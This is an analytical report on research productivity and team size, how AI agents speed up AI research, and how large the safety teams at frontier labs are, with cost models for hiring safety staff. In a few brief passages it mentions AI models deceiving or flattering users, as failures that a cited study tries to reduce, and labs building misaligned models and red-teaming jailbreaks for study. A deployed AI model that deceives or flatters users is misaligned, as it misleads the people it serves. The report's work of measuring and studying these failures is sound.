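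Larger universities and institutes may produce more per person than smaller ones, as most of the studies of whole institutions in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* found. In a larger institution, more people can share expensive equipment and support staff. But large universities may also attract better researchers, so the studies don't prove that growth itself raises output per person.

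Teams that mix fields tend to combine ideas in more unusual ways, but they can be harder to run. For *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and colleagues measured the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects started and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more in total, but the more disciplines a group contained, the less it gained from extra members.

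Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports that among multidisciplinary groups, publications per researcher were 42% lower in groups of 13 than in groups of five. Members of the large groups among these said they did not know their colleagues well and had trouble communicating, which suggests coordination problems were part of the cause.

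Despite the 42% fall in output per person, the larger groups published more in total. If each member of a group of five produces one unit, the group produces 5, while 13 people at 0.58 each produce about 7.5. The larger group has 2.6 times as many people but produces only 1.5 times as much, which corresponds to output growing as group size to the power of about 0.43. The eight extra people add 2.5 units, or about a third of a unit each. That third of a unit, rather than the larger group's average of 0.58 per person, is the figure to compare with the cost of another salary.

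## Do these findings hold in AI research?

A machine-learning researcher who joins an AI company needs computing power, or "compute". Researchers test most ideas by training a model, often a small one, and every test uses compute that a colleague could have used. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

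Estimates of crowding from biology laboratories, patents and national economies are only a rough guide to AI companies, which have a different mix of costs. The evidence on team size is also weaker for AI research, because computer science was one of the exceptions in the 2019 study.

### Estimates for software and machine learning

Researchers can measure progress on a program by how much less compute it needs to do the same task. Erdil and colleagues used such measurements to estimate the ratio λ / (1 − φ), which they call the returns to research effort. If the ratio is 0.5, a field whose research effort grows by 10% a year will eventually improve by 5% a year. The ratio is about 0.27 for the US economy, while Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips imply about 5, so a value from one field can be badly wrong for another.

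Their most detailed software case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in compute. They measured research effort as the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing changes to the program. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08), so doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%. Each doubling of the program's efficiency reduced the progress from a given number of tests by about 28%. The ratio was 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

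The Stockfish data allow a more precise estimate of λ than data on the American economy because tests and efficiency did not rise in step. A λ of zero fitted the data significantly worse. However, developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. They also counted experiments rather than programmers, so their result is a better guide to what a lab would gain from adding compute than to what it would gain from adding staff.

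For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over many years. They combined each rate with deliberately vague starting assumptions and measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Returns to research effort (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
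| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

These figures reveal almost nothing about crowding. In computer vision, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.0.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for large language models. Each year, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell to about a third, while frontier labs' staff and stock of chips both grew about threefold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives a ratio of about 1. Other estimates they list put the yearly gain in efficiency between 1.5-fold for small models and tenfold for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, these estimates would give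 ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1.

This shortcut can mislead when growth has not been steady. For Stockfish, it gave 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. Staff and compute also grew together at the labs, so we can't tell from these figures what would have happened if only the staff had tripled.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of compute?

If researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, adding staff without adding compute makes the wait longer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 0, a lab needs the two in fixed proportions, so an extra researcher without extra compute adds nothing. If σ is well above 1, extra researchers can make up for much of the missing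 compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

The table shows what different values would mean for a lab that hires researchers but buys no compute. It assumes that researchers and compute matter equally at the start and that researchers don't hinder one another's work.

| σ | Research output with twice the researchers | Research output with ten times the researchers |
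|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |

Unless σ is close to 0, its value makes little difference to a lab that doubles its staff, but it matters much more to one that uses AI to multiply its research labour tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If compute can easily replace researchers, labs that spend efficiently should have bought much more compute per researcher. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) was 2.58.

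But AI models also became much larger, and researchers may need larger experiments to improve them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing a lab's total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An estimate of 0 would mean that researchers can't replace compute at all, whereas the first estimate implied that they could do so fairly easily.

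The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The size of the share would not affect σ if it was constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments each lab could run. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three, although the two sources may define training differently. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

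Large experiments are probably hard to replace, because some improvements to algorithms save little compute in a small model and a great deal in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers who tested it only on small models might discard it. Davidson expects such algorithms to have little effect on forecasts of AI progress, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Even so, a new researcher who works on them may need a share of the lab's largest experiments.

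In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This suggests that researchers' ideas matter more than the size of the final training run. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs need compute to find better algorithms as well as to train the models they release.

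### Crowded fields and narrower topics

When a field grows, its members may also crowd into the same topics. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that when researchers publish very many papers each year, readers and reviewers have too little time to recognise unfamiliar ideas. They found that in large fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous. New papers rarely became highly cited and were unlikely to disrupt earlier work.

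A field's size may not cause its agreement on a few central papers. In their supplementary material, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. In that case, the agreement would cause the growth. Another objection, to the result on disruption, is that D falls as reference lists lengthen.

Chu and Evans's explanation depends on what happens to published papers, so it applies only partly inside a company. A research manager can ask a colleague to explain an odd idea, which a journal's readers can't easily do. But staff at rival labs read many of the same papers, which could lead them to the same few topics.

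AI tools may narrow research too. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), trained a language model to find which of 41.3 million papers came from research that used AI. The model scored 0.875 against expert labels, where 1 means no errors. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

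The tools probably account for only part of the gains for individuals, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt them. The study covered physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, according to Physics World, so it describes people who apply AI to other subjects, not those who build it. The narrowing may happen because scientists choose problems with plenty of data. If so, it would also affect AI researchers who prefer problems with a ready-made benchmark.

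AI can broaden research as well as narrow it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no known structure increased by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Scientists had been avoiding proteins they knew too little about, and AlphaFold supplied some of the missing knowledge. A tool's effect on the range of topics may therefore depend on whether it helps people study what they had neglected or do more of what they already did.

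### Ideas waiting for tests

AlphaFold changed which proteins scientists studied but barely changed the rate at which they determined protein structures by experiment. When AI speeds up one stage of research, the total gain depends on the stages it doesn't speed up. If reading and writing take 40% of a project's time and AI halves that, the project still takes 80% as long as before.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that this is already happening. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported that they spent substantial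 time checking AI's output and leaned towards safer questions.

The time savings are scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. The backlog could also have grown because AI suggested more hypotheses, including poor ones. In Annelies Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that discovery is still limited by the kinds of task that AI may not yet be very good at.

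The way scientists use AI fits this picture. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a correction or a check.

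Machine learning has an advantage over biology here because an AI system can write and run the code for an experiment without a laboratory. Compute then limits how many ideas researchers can test. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, which take more resources to test. A lab that already has more ideas than it can test would gain little from recruits who mainly contribute ideas. It would gain more from compute, or from people who can tell which ideas are worth testing.

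### AI agents as added researchers

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as writing, running and correcting a program. A lab can start a thousand agents in a day, so how much each added researcher contributes matters more than ever to AI companies. Agents also use compute that the lab could spend on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

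Engineers report large gains from AI. According to the same review, technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of about four times. Gains in overall progress should be smaller, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and capabilities also depend on the compute and data used in training. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, guesses that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

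METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually wide access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to its research. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings show Anthropic has already passed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

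Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the faster progress then comes from that compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

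software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone would speed up progress 1.46-fold, doubling compute alone 1.37-fold and doubling both twofold. Quadrupling labour without adding compute would speed it up only 2.1-fold. After allowing for the growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half. The formula assumes that σ is 1 and that adding labour and compute together causes no crowding. No one has established either assumption, but Tadepalli argues that the conclusion does not depend on this exact formula.

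Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They roughly estimate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this effect has been growing.

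Agents may also duplicate one another's work more than people do, because a lab often runs many copies of the same model. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a test of this tendency in which language models proposed ideas based on recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists rated the ideas derived from their own papers. Models without a separate reasoning stage produced a narrow cluster of ideas. Reasoning models explored a wider range, but no model proposed on its own that an effect might not exist, as human scientists sometimes do.

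Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the experts about which ideas were good. A lab would therefore have trouble using one group of agents to filter another group's ideas, although a model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than leading models. The study did not cover machine learning, where an experiment can often show whether an idea is good, with no need for a judge.

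Researchers have measured the returns to parallel agents only on a small scale, as in the *AgentRxiv* comparison of one group of agents with three. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much labs spend on running AI for research, and they list the returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams among the figures they would most like to see. They propose a randomised experiment on staff and compute, and suggest that labs could run it more cheaply with agents in place of people. This version would measure how agents use extra compute, but human recruits might use it differently.

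## How large are the safety teams at frontier labs?

How many people a lab should add to its safety teams depends on how many it already has, which outsiders can only guess at. Estimates for OpenAI range from about 15 people to about 200. Hiring 50 researchers would enlarge a team of 200 by only a quarter. It would more than quadruple a team of 15, which would bring the problems of training newcomers and finding enough good candidates.

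### A count of the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each (two people working half-time count as one). The total was 604, twice McAleese's estimate for 2022, and his model showed it growing by 21% a year. He estimated that about 500 more people did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

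Frontier labs made up 15% of McAleese's technical total, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. The largest entry was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. METR had 31, one more than Google DeepMind.

These figures are rough. McAleese looked at team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the labs, he relied partly on their research agendas and published work. He counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), though he acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

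In the comments, one reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that one organisation was listed twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other, and McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on governing the most advanced AI. The non-technical total may therefore be too high.

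The technical total is more likely to be too low than too high. One reader pointed out that McAleese's first count had fewer than 50 technical researchers in the field in 2016, while his second had more than 100 for the same year. If he was still missing people at the same rate, the true total for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher than his count, or between 900 and 1,200.

However, part of that revision came from a change of method. The second count assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010. This inflates the totals for the early years, as McAleese acknowledged, and therefore probably makes growth look slower than it was. One reader estimated that the rest of AI research was growing by 30 to 40% a year and concluded that safety was falling behind. That may be true, but the 21% figure is too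 uncertain to show it.

### Olson's count of four labs

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson gave "a rough estimate" of how many people work on AI safety. The column is behind a paywall, so the figures here come from an anonymous summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. According to the summary, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

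Mentat points out that the count comes without a definition of a safety role. A count that included alignment research, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy work and moderating harmful use would be much larger than one that used McAleese's definition.

The 3.4% share is also hard to interpret, because the 11,000 employees include sales staff, lawyers and others who do no research. An analysis of job advertisements by the research group Epoch AI found that sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Hiring salespeople lowers a lab's safety share even if its safety and capabilities teams stay the same size. Safety staff as a share of research staff would be a better measure, but neither count provides it.

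OpenAI's growth could considerably lower the share of its staff who work on safety. According to the anonymous blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026), the company had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If 200 of the 4,500 (4.4%) worked on safety, OpenAI would need about 355 safety staff to keep the same share of 8,000.

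### What the labs report about themselves

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked the labs three times how large their safety teams are. In its survey, it asks companies to name each team that focuses mainly on technical safety research, describe the team's work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once.

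In the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number for its safety staff. It reported "10+" people in its Safety Center. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and Google DeepMind left the question blank, though it answered others. Companies could skip any question, and the Institute had told them it would publish their answers in full, so rivals would have seen any figure they gave.

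Earlier answers were a little more informative. For the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, xAI reported three people in one safety team and one in another, while Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, said the information was confidential. For the December 2025 edition, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people.

| Company | McAleese, 2025 | Company's own answers, 2025–2026 | Olson, March 2026 |
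|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | Described or named teams, no number | About 200 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Named teams, no number | About 170 with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | No answer | About 170 with Anthropic |
| Meta | 5 | Named teams, no number | Not counted |
| xAI | Not counted | 4 (July 2025) | 2 or 3 |
| Z.ai | Not counted | 20 to 30 (December 2025), then 10+ (July 2026) | Not counted |

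Z.ai's July count of its safety staff was about half its December count, but the two counts covered different teams. The December count included the safety team, the evaluation team and the post-training team, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training. The July count covered only the Safety Center. A company's count of its own safety staff can therefore vary widely depending on which teams it includes.

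The sources agree most closely on xAI, where every figure for the size of the safety team is four or lower. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2026 that it had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

### How labs divide the work

The team names in the survey answers show what safety staff do. The table groups them by type of work.

| Type of work | What the staff do | Companies that listed it in July 2026 |
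|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study the computations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Alignment research and evaluations | Test whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and look for ways to prevent it | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure whether a model could help someone carry out, for example, a cyberattack | OpenAI, Meta |
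| Red teaming | Attack a model, or use it as an attacker would, to find weaknesses | Anthropic, Meta |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections against misuse | Anthropic, Z.ai |

Companies use different names for similar work, so a company missing from a row may still do that work. OpenAI's list was the most detailed, with eight "subteams and projects". One studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and another tries to automate alignment research.

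The Institute asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Product safety includes training a model to refuse harmful requests and blocking "jailbreaks", the prompts people use to get around that training. Forward-looking research includes interpretability and deliberately creating misaligned models to study them. Z.ai classified its whole Safety Center as product safety. At xAI in 2025, three people worked on both fundamental research and jailbreak prevention, and the fourth worked only on product safety.

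The number of safety teams at a lab is a poor guide to how many people work together on a project. If OpenAI's safety staff were spread evenly over its eight areas, a total of 200 would put 25 people in each, who could run one large project or eight small ones. A total of 15 would put about two people in each, and some staff would probably have to work in several areas. The teams with known sizes are small. Z.ai's figures imply seven to ten people in each of its three teams, and OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which it closed in February 2026, had six or seven. These are all group sizes, so they cannot be compared directly with the author counts in studies of team size.

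### Why the estimates for OpenAI differ so much

Olson's figure for OpenAI is about 13 times McAleese's. The two counts are less than 15 months apart, so growth can explain only a little of the gap. At 21% a year, McAleese's 15 people would become 18 after a year. Even if McAleese had missed half of OpenAI's safety researchers, as the most pessimistic reader's correction implies, the total after a year would be only about 36.

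The same corrections nearly close the gap for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Doubling McAleese's combined figure of 70 gives 140, and a year's growth raises that to about 170, which is also the number left over from Olson's count. This match may be a coincidence, because the doubling is a reader's guess about the whole field and Olson's remainder comes from rounded, second-hand figures. Still, it suggests that the two counts differ mainly on OpenAI.

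Different definitions of safety staff probably explain most of that difference. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the work of OpenAI's safety systems organisation as including model alignment, reward systems that use written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Much of this work supports product releases, and McAleese would have left out staff who did not work full-time on advancing safety research. Adding the ten people at OpenAI he listed under governance brings his total to only 25.

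His reliance on publications may also have made OpenAI's safety team look smaller than it is. The Future of Life Institute's list of technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks has 20 papers from Anthropic in 2025 and nine each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If OpenAI had 15 safety researchers, they published 0.6 papers each that year, close to the rate of about 0.5 for a group of ten in the British biology survey by Cook and colleagues. If it had 200, they published about 0.045 papers each.

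The lower headcount therefore implies a normal publication rate, but this only weakly supports that headcount, because McAleese inferred it partly from the company's publications. The higher headcount is plausible if most safety staff test models, build safeguards or write for internal readers. The Institute's list also leaves out safety papers unrelated to extreme risks.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated what share of each lab's publications was about safety, and concluded that OpenAI did much better than its reputation and was improving. The essay cautions that it compared DeepMind's papers with posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, and that OpenAI seems to publish posts more selectively than Anthropic. Neither the number of papers nor safety's share of them measures how many people work on safety.

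On this evidence, 15 is too low a count of everyone at OpenAI whose main job is safety, and 200 may be too high a count of those doing research. Anyone using either number to plan hiring needs to know which group the new staff would join.

### Reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI has also repeatedly reorganized its safety teams. In 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, then dissolved it in May 2024. According to Miao (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to take over, then closed it in February 2026. Its six members (seven according to Intelligibberish) moved to research and product teams.

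A count by team would show six or seven fewer safety staff after February, but some of those people may have continued similar work in their new teams. A count by team could also be too high, if a lab moves engineers into a department with "safety" in its name without changing what they do.

OpenAI made a larger change in July. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and all the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The Future of Life Institute's survey results, published the same month, still listed Heidecke as one of the two leaders of OpenAI's safety research.

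Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the aim was to involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases. According to Miao, Chen also wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. That is a reason to bring the teams closer together, but doing so makes safety staff harder to count, because many people may spend only part of their time on safety when safety staff and other researchers work on the same model under the same manager.

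Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish. Miao reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been adjusting the structure of their safety teams. A leader's departure does not show whether a team is growing or shrinking, since a company can lose its head of safety while hiring dozens of junior researchers.

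## What does the evidence imply for enlarging a lab's safety teams?

People can use each of the main findings about science to argue against enlarging a safety staff, but these arguments usually leave out a premise, often the weakest one.

### "Small teams disrupt, so keep the safety staff small"

This argument assumes that small teams produce more disruptive work and that a larger staff works in larger teams. The evidence for the first assumption is slight and disputed. Leibel and Bornmann's analyses give it the best support, but even they doubt that the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

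By adding new teams, a lab can hire more staff without enlarging its existing ones. But if all the recruits are junior and nobody new leads a project, the existing leaders will end up with larger teams. To keep its teams small, a lab has to recruit or promote project leaders as fast as it recruits everyone else.

If small teams do disrupt more, that is a reason for a lab to hire more safety researchers. According to the University of Chicago, the 2019 study suggests that a collection of independent small teams may handle some complex questions better than one large consortium. A lab with 15 safety researchers can run only three teams of five, so it needs more people to try more approaches with teams of that size.

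A team's small size also reveals little about how its members work. In October 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was recruiting ten researchers for a new Alignment & Preparedness team, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026). The team will have hubs in China and the United States. That may matter as much as its size, because people in different cities are less likely to come up with research ideas together.

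### "Ideas get harder to find, so more staff are wasted"

Research productivity has fallen in most of the technologies that economists have studied, though nobody has measured it in AI safety. If safety researchers are also becoming less productive, a lab will need more of them to maintain the same rate of progress, as chip makers did.

Safety staff also have to keep pace with the models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other labs. The table shows how many safety staff a lab would need if safety work had to speed up by the same factor.

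| Increase in the pace of safety work | Staff needed if λ is 1 | Staff needed if λ is 0.75 | Staff needed if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.9 times | 4.1 times | 8.4 times |

These figures assume that safety problems don't get harder and that AI doesn't help safety staff, though it probably helps them a good deal. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR doubts that the gains are so large, partly because its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined. If safety researchers gained as much from AI as their colleagues who improve the models, they might keep pace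 without hiring.

There is good reason to expect safety teams to gain less from AI than capabilities teams. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Capabilities work usually has a crisp target, such as a benchmark score. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they must rely on indirect signs, and interpreting those is a fuzzy task. If AI speeds up crisp work more than fuzzy work, safety research will fall behind unless labs add safety researchers or slow capabilities work.

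A young field may also have easy problems left, which would make research productivity high. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures in small models, such as deception and flattery of the user. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, so improvements that took little compute were still available for well-known failures in 2026.

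The study also offers weak evidence that newcomers can reach the frontier quickly. Its 28 human participants had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Chen and his co-authors chose them for that record, though, so the average newcomer may take longer.

Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on the harder problem of training AI to do fuzzy tasks that people cannot judge reliably. The easy-problems argument therefore supports hiring people to work on measurable failures more than it supports hiring them for the open problems that may matter most.

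### What would ten more researchers add?

Each new hire probably adds less than the one before, since most estimates of λ are below 1. Whether a lab should still hire depends on what the extra output is worth and what else the money could buy.

Suppose a safety group of 50 hires ten people who are as able as its present staff and need no training. The group's compute budget stays the same, and its output grows in proportion to its headcount to the power λ. Chen and his co-authors pay their human researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, ten recruits would cost $3 million a year, although senior people at frontier labs may cost far more.

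| λ | Rise in the group's output | Extra output, measured in average researchers | Cost of adding one average researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | $300,000 |
| 0.75 | 15% | 7.3 | $410,000 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.8 | $630,000 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 2.3 | $1.3 million |

The cost rises about fourfold from the top of the table to the bottom, which could matter a great deal in an ordinary business. It matters less if the work prevents a disaster. If a catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, even $1.3 million is worth spending to reduce its probability by more than about one in 770,000. A lab would bear only part of that loss, so it may stop hiring long before additional hires stop benefiting everyone else.

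This calculation justifies almost any spending that reduces the risk at all, so it cannot show that hiring is the best use of the money. To show that, a lab would have to compare hiring with spending on compute, grants to outside researchers and AI agents.

**Compute.** In the formula that Tadepalli uses, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute one of 0.45. If ten recruits have to share the existing compute, the formula implies a λ of 0.55 even if they don't slow anyone down. It also implies that the group, whose original 50 researchers cost $15 million a year, should spend about $12 million a year on compute, or $245,000 per researcher. Another dollar of compute adds about 2.5 times as much as another dollar of pay if the group spends only $5 million on compute, but about a quarter as much if it spends $50 million.

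The formula describes progress in capabilities, and nobody has estimated the exponents for safety work. They probably differ between theoretical work and testing large models. Still, the rule shows that a lab needs to know the group's compute budget before deciding whether to hire.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts by assuming that a lab gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. If the lab spent $10 billion a year on compute, safety research would get $500 million, or $10 million for each of the 50 researchers. By Tadepalli's formula, such a group would have far too few people. But the 5% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and a lab's real share may be much smaller. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligence,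 the task of its short-lived superalignment team.

Gan also estimates what extra safety compute could achieve. Taking this compute from customers, mostly early on, deprives them of the equivalent of about two months of service. In the model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These figures come from a scenario built on people's judgments of risk and are not forecasts. Gan models compute but not researchers, and so assumes that the lab already has enough people to use the extra compute.

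A lab may also respond to better safety work by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses similar assumptions to model several competing labs. In the model, when a rule makes every lab give 25% of its compute to safety, the labs raise their capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs race faster, which cancels 26 to 34% of the gain. If real labs behave this way, hiring more safety researchers will reduce the risk by less than it would if the labs kept their pace.

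Suppose a grant to an outside researcher costs as much as a recruit, and the outsider doesn't duplicate the lab's work. If λ is 0.5, the grant does as well as the hire when the outsider is only about half as productive as the lab's average researcher. If λ is 0.25, the outsider needs to be only about a quarter as productive. Some crowding occurs across a whole field, so the grant's actual advantage is smaller.

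Outsiders also lack access to the lab's unreleased models and largest computers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 advanced chips, far beyond a university's means. Universities do have plenty of students who want to work on safety. Grants therefore suit research that needs only small or public models.

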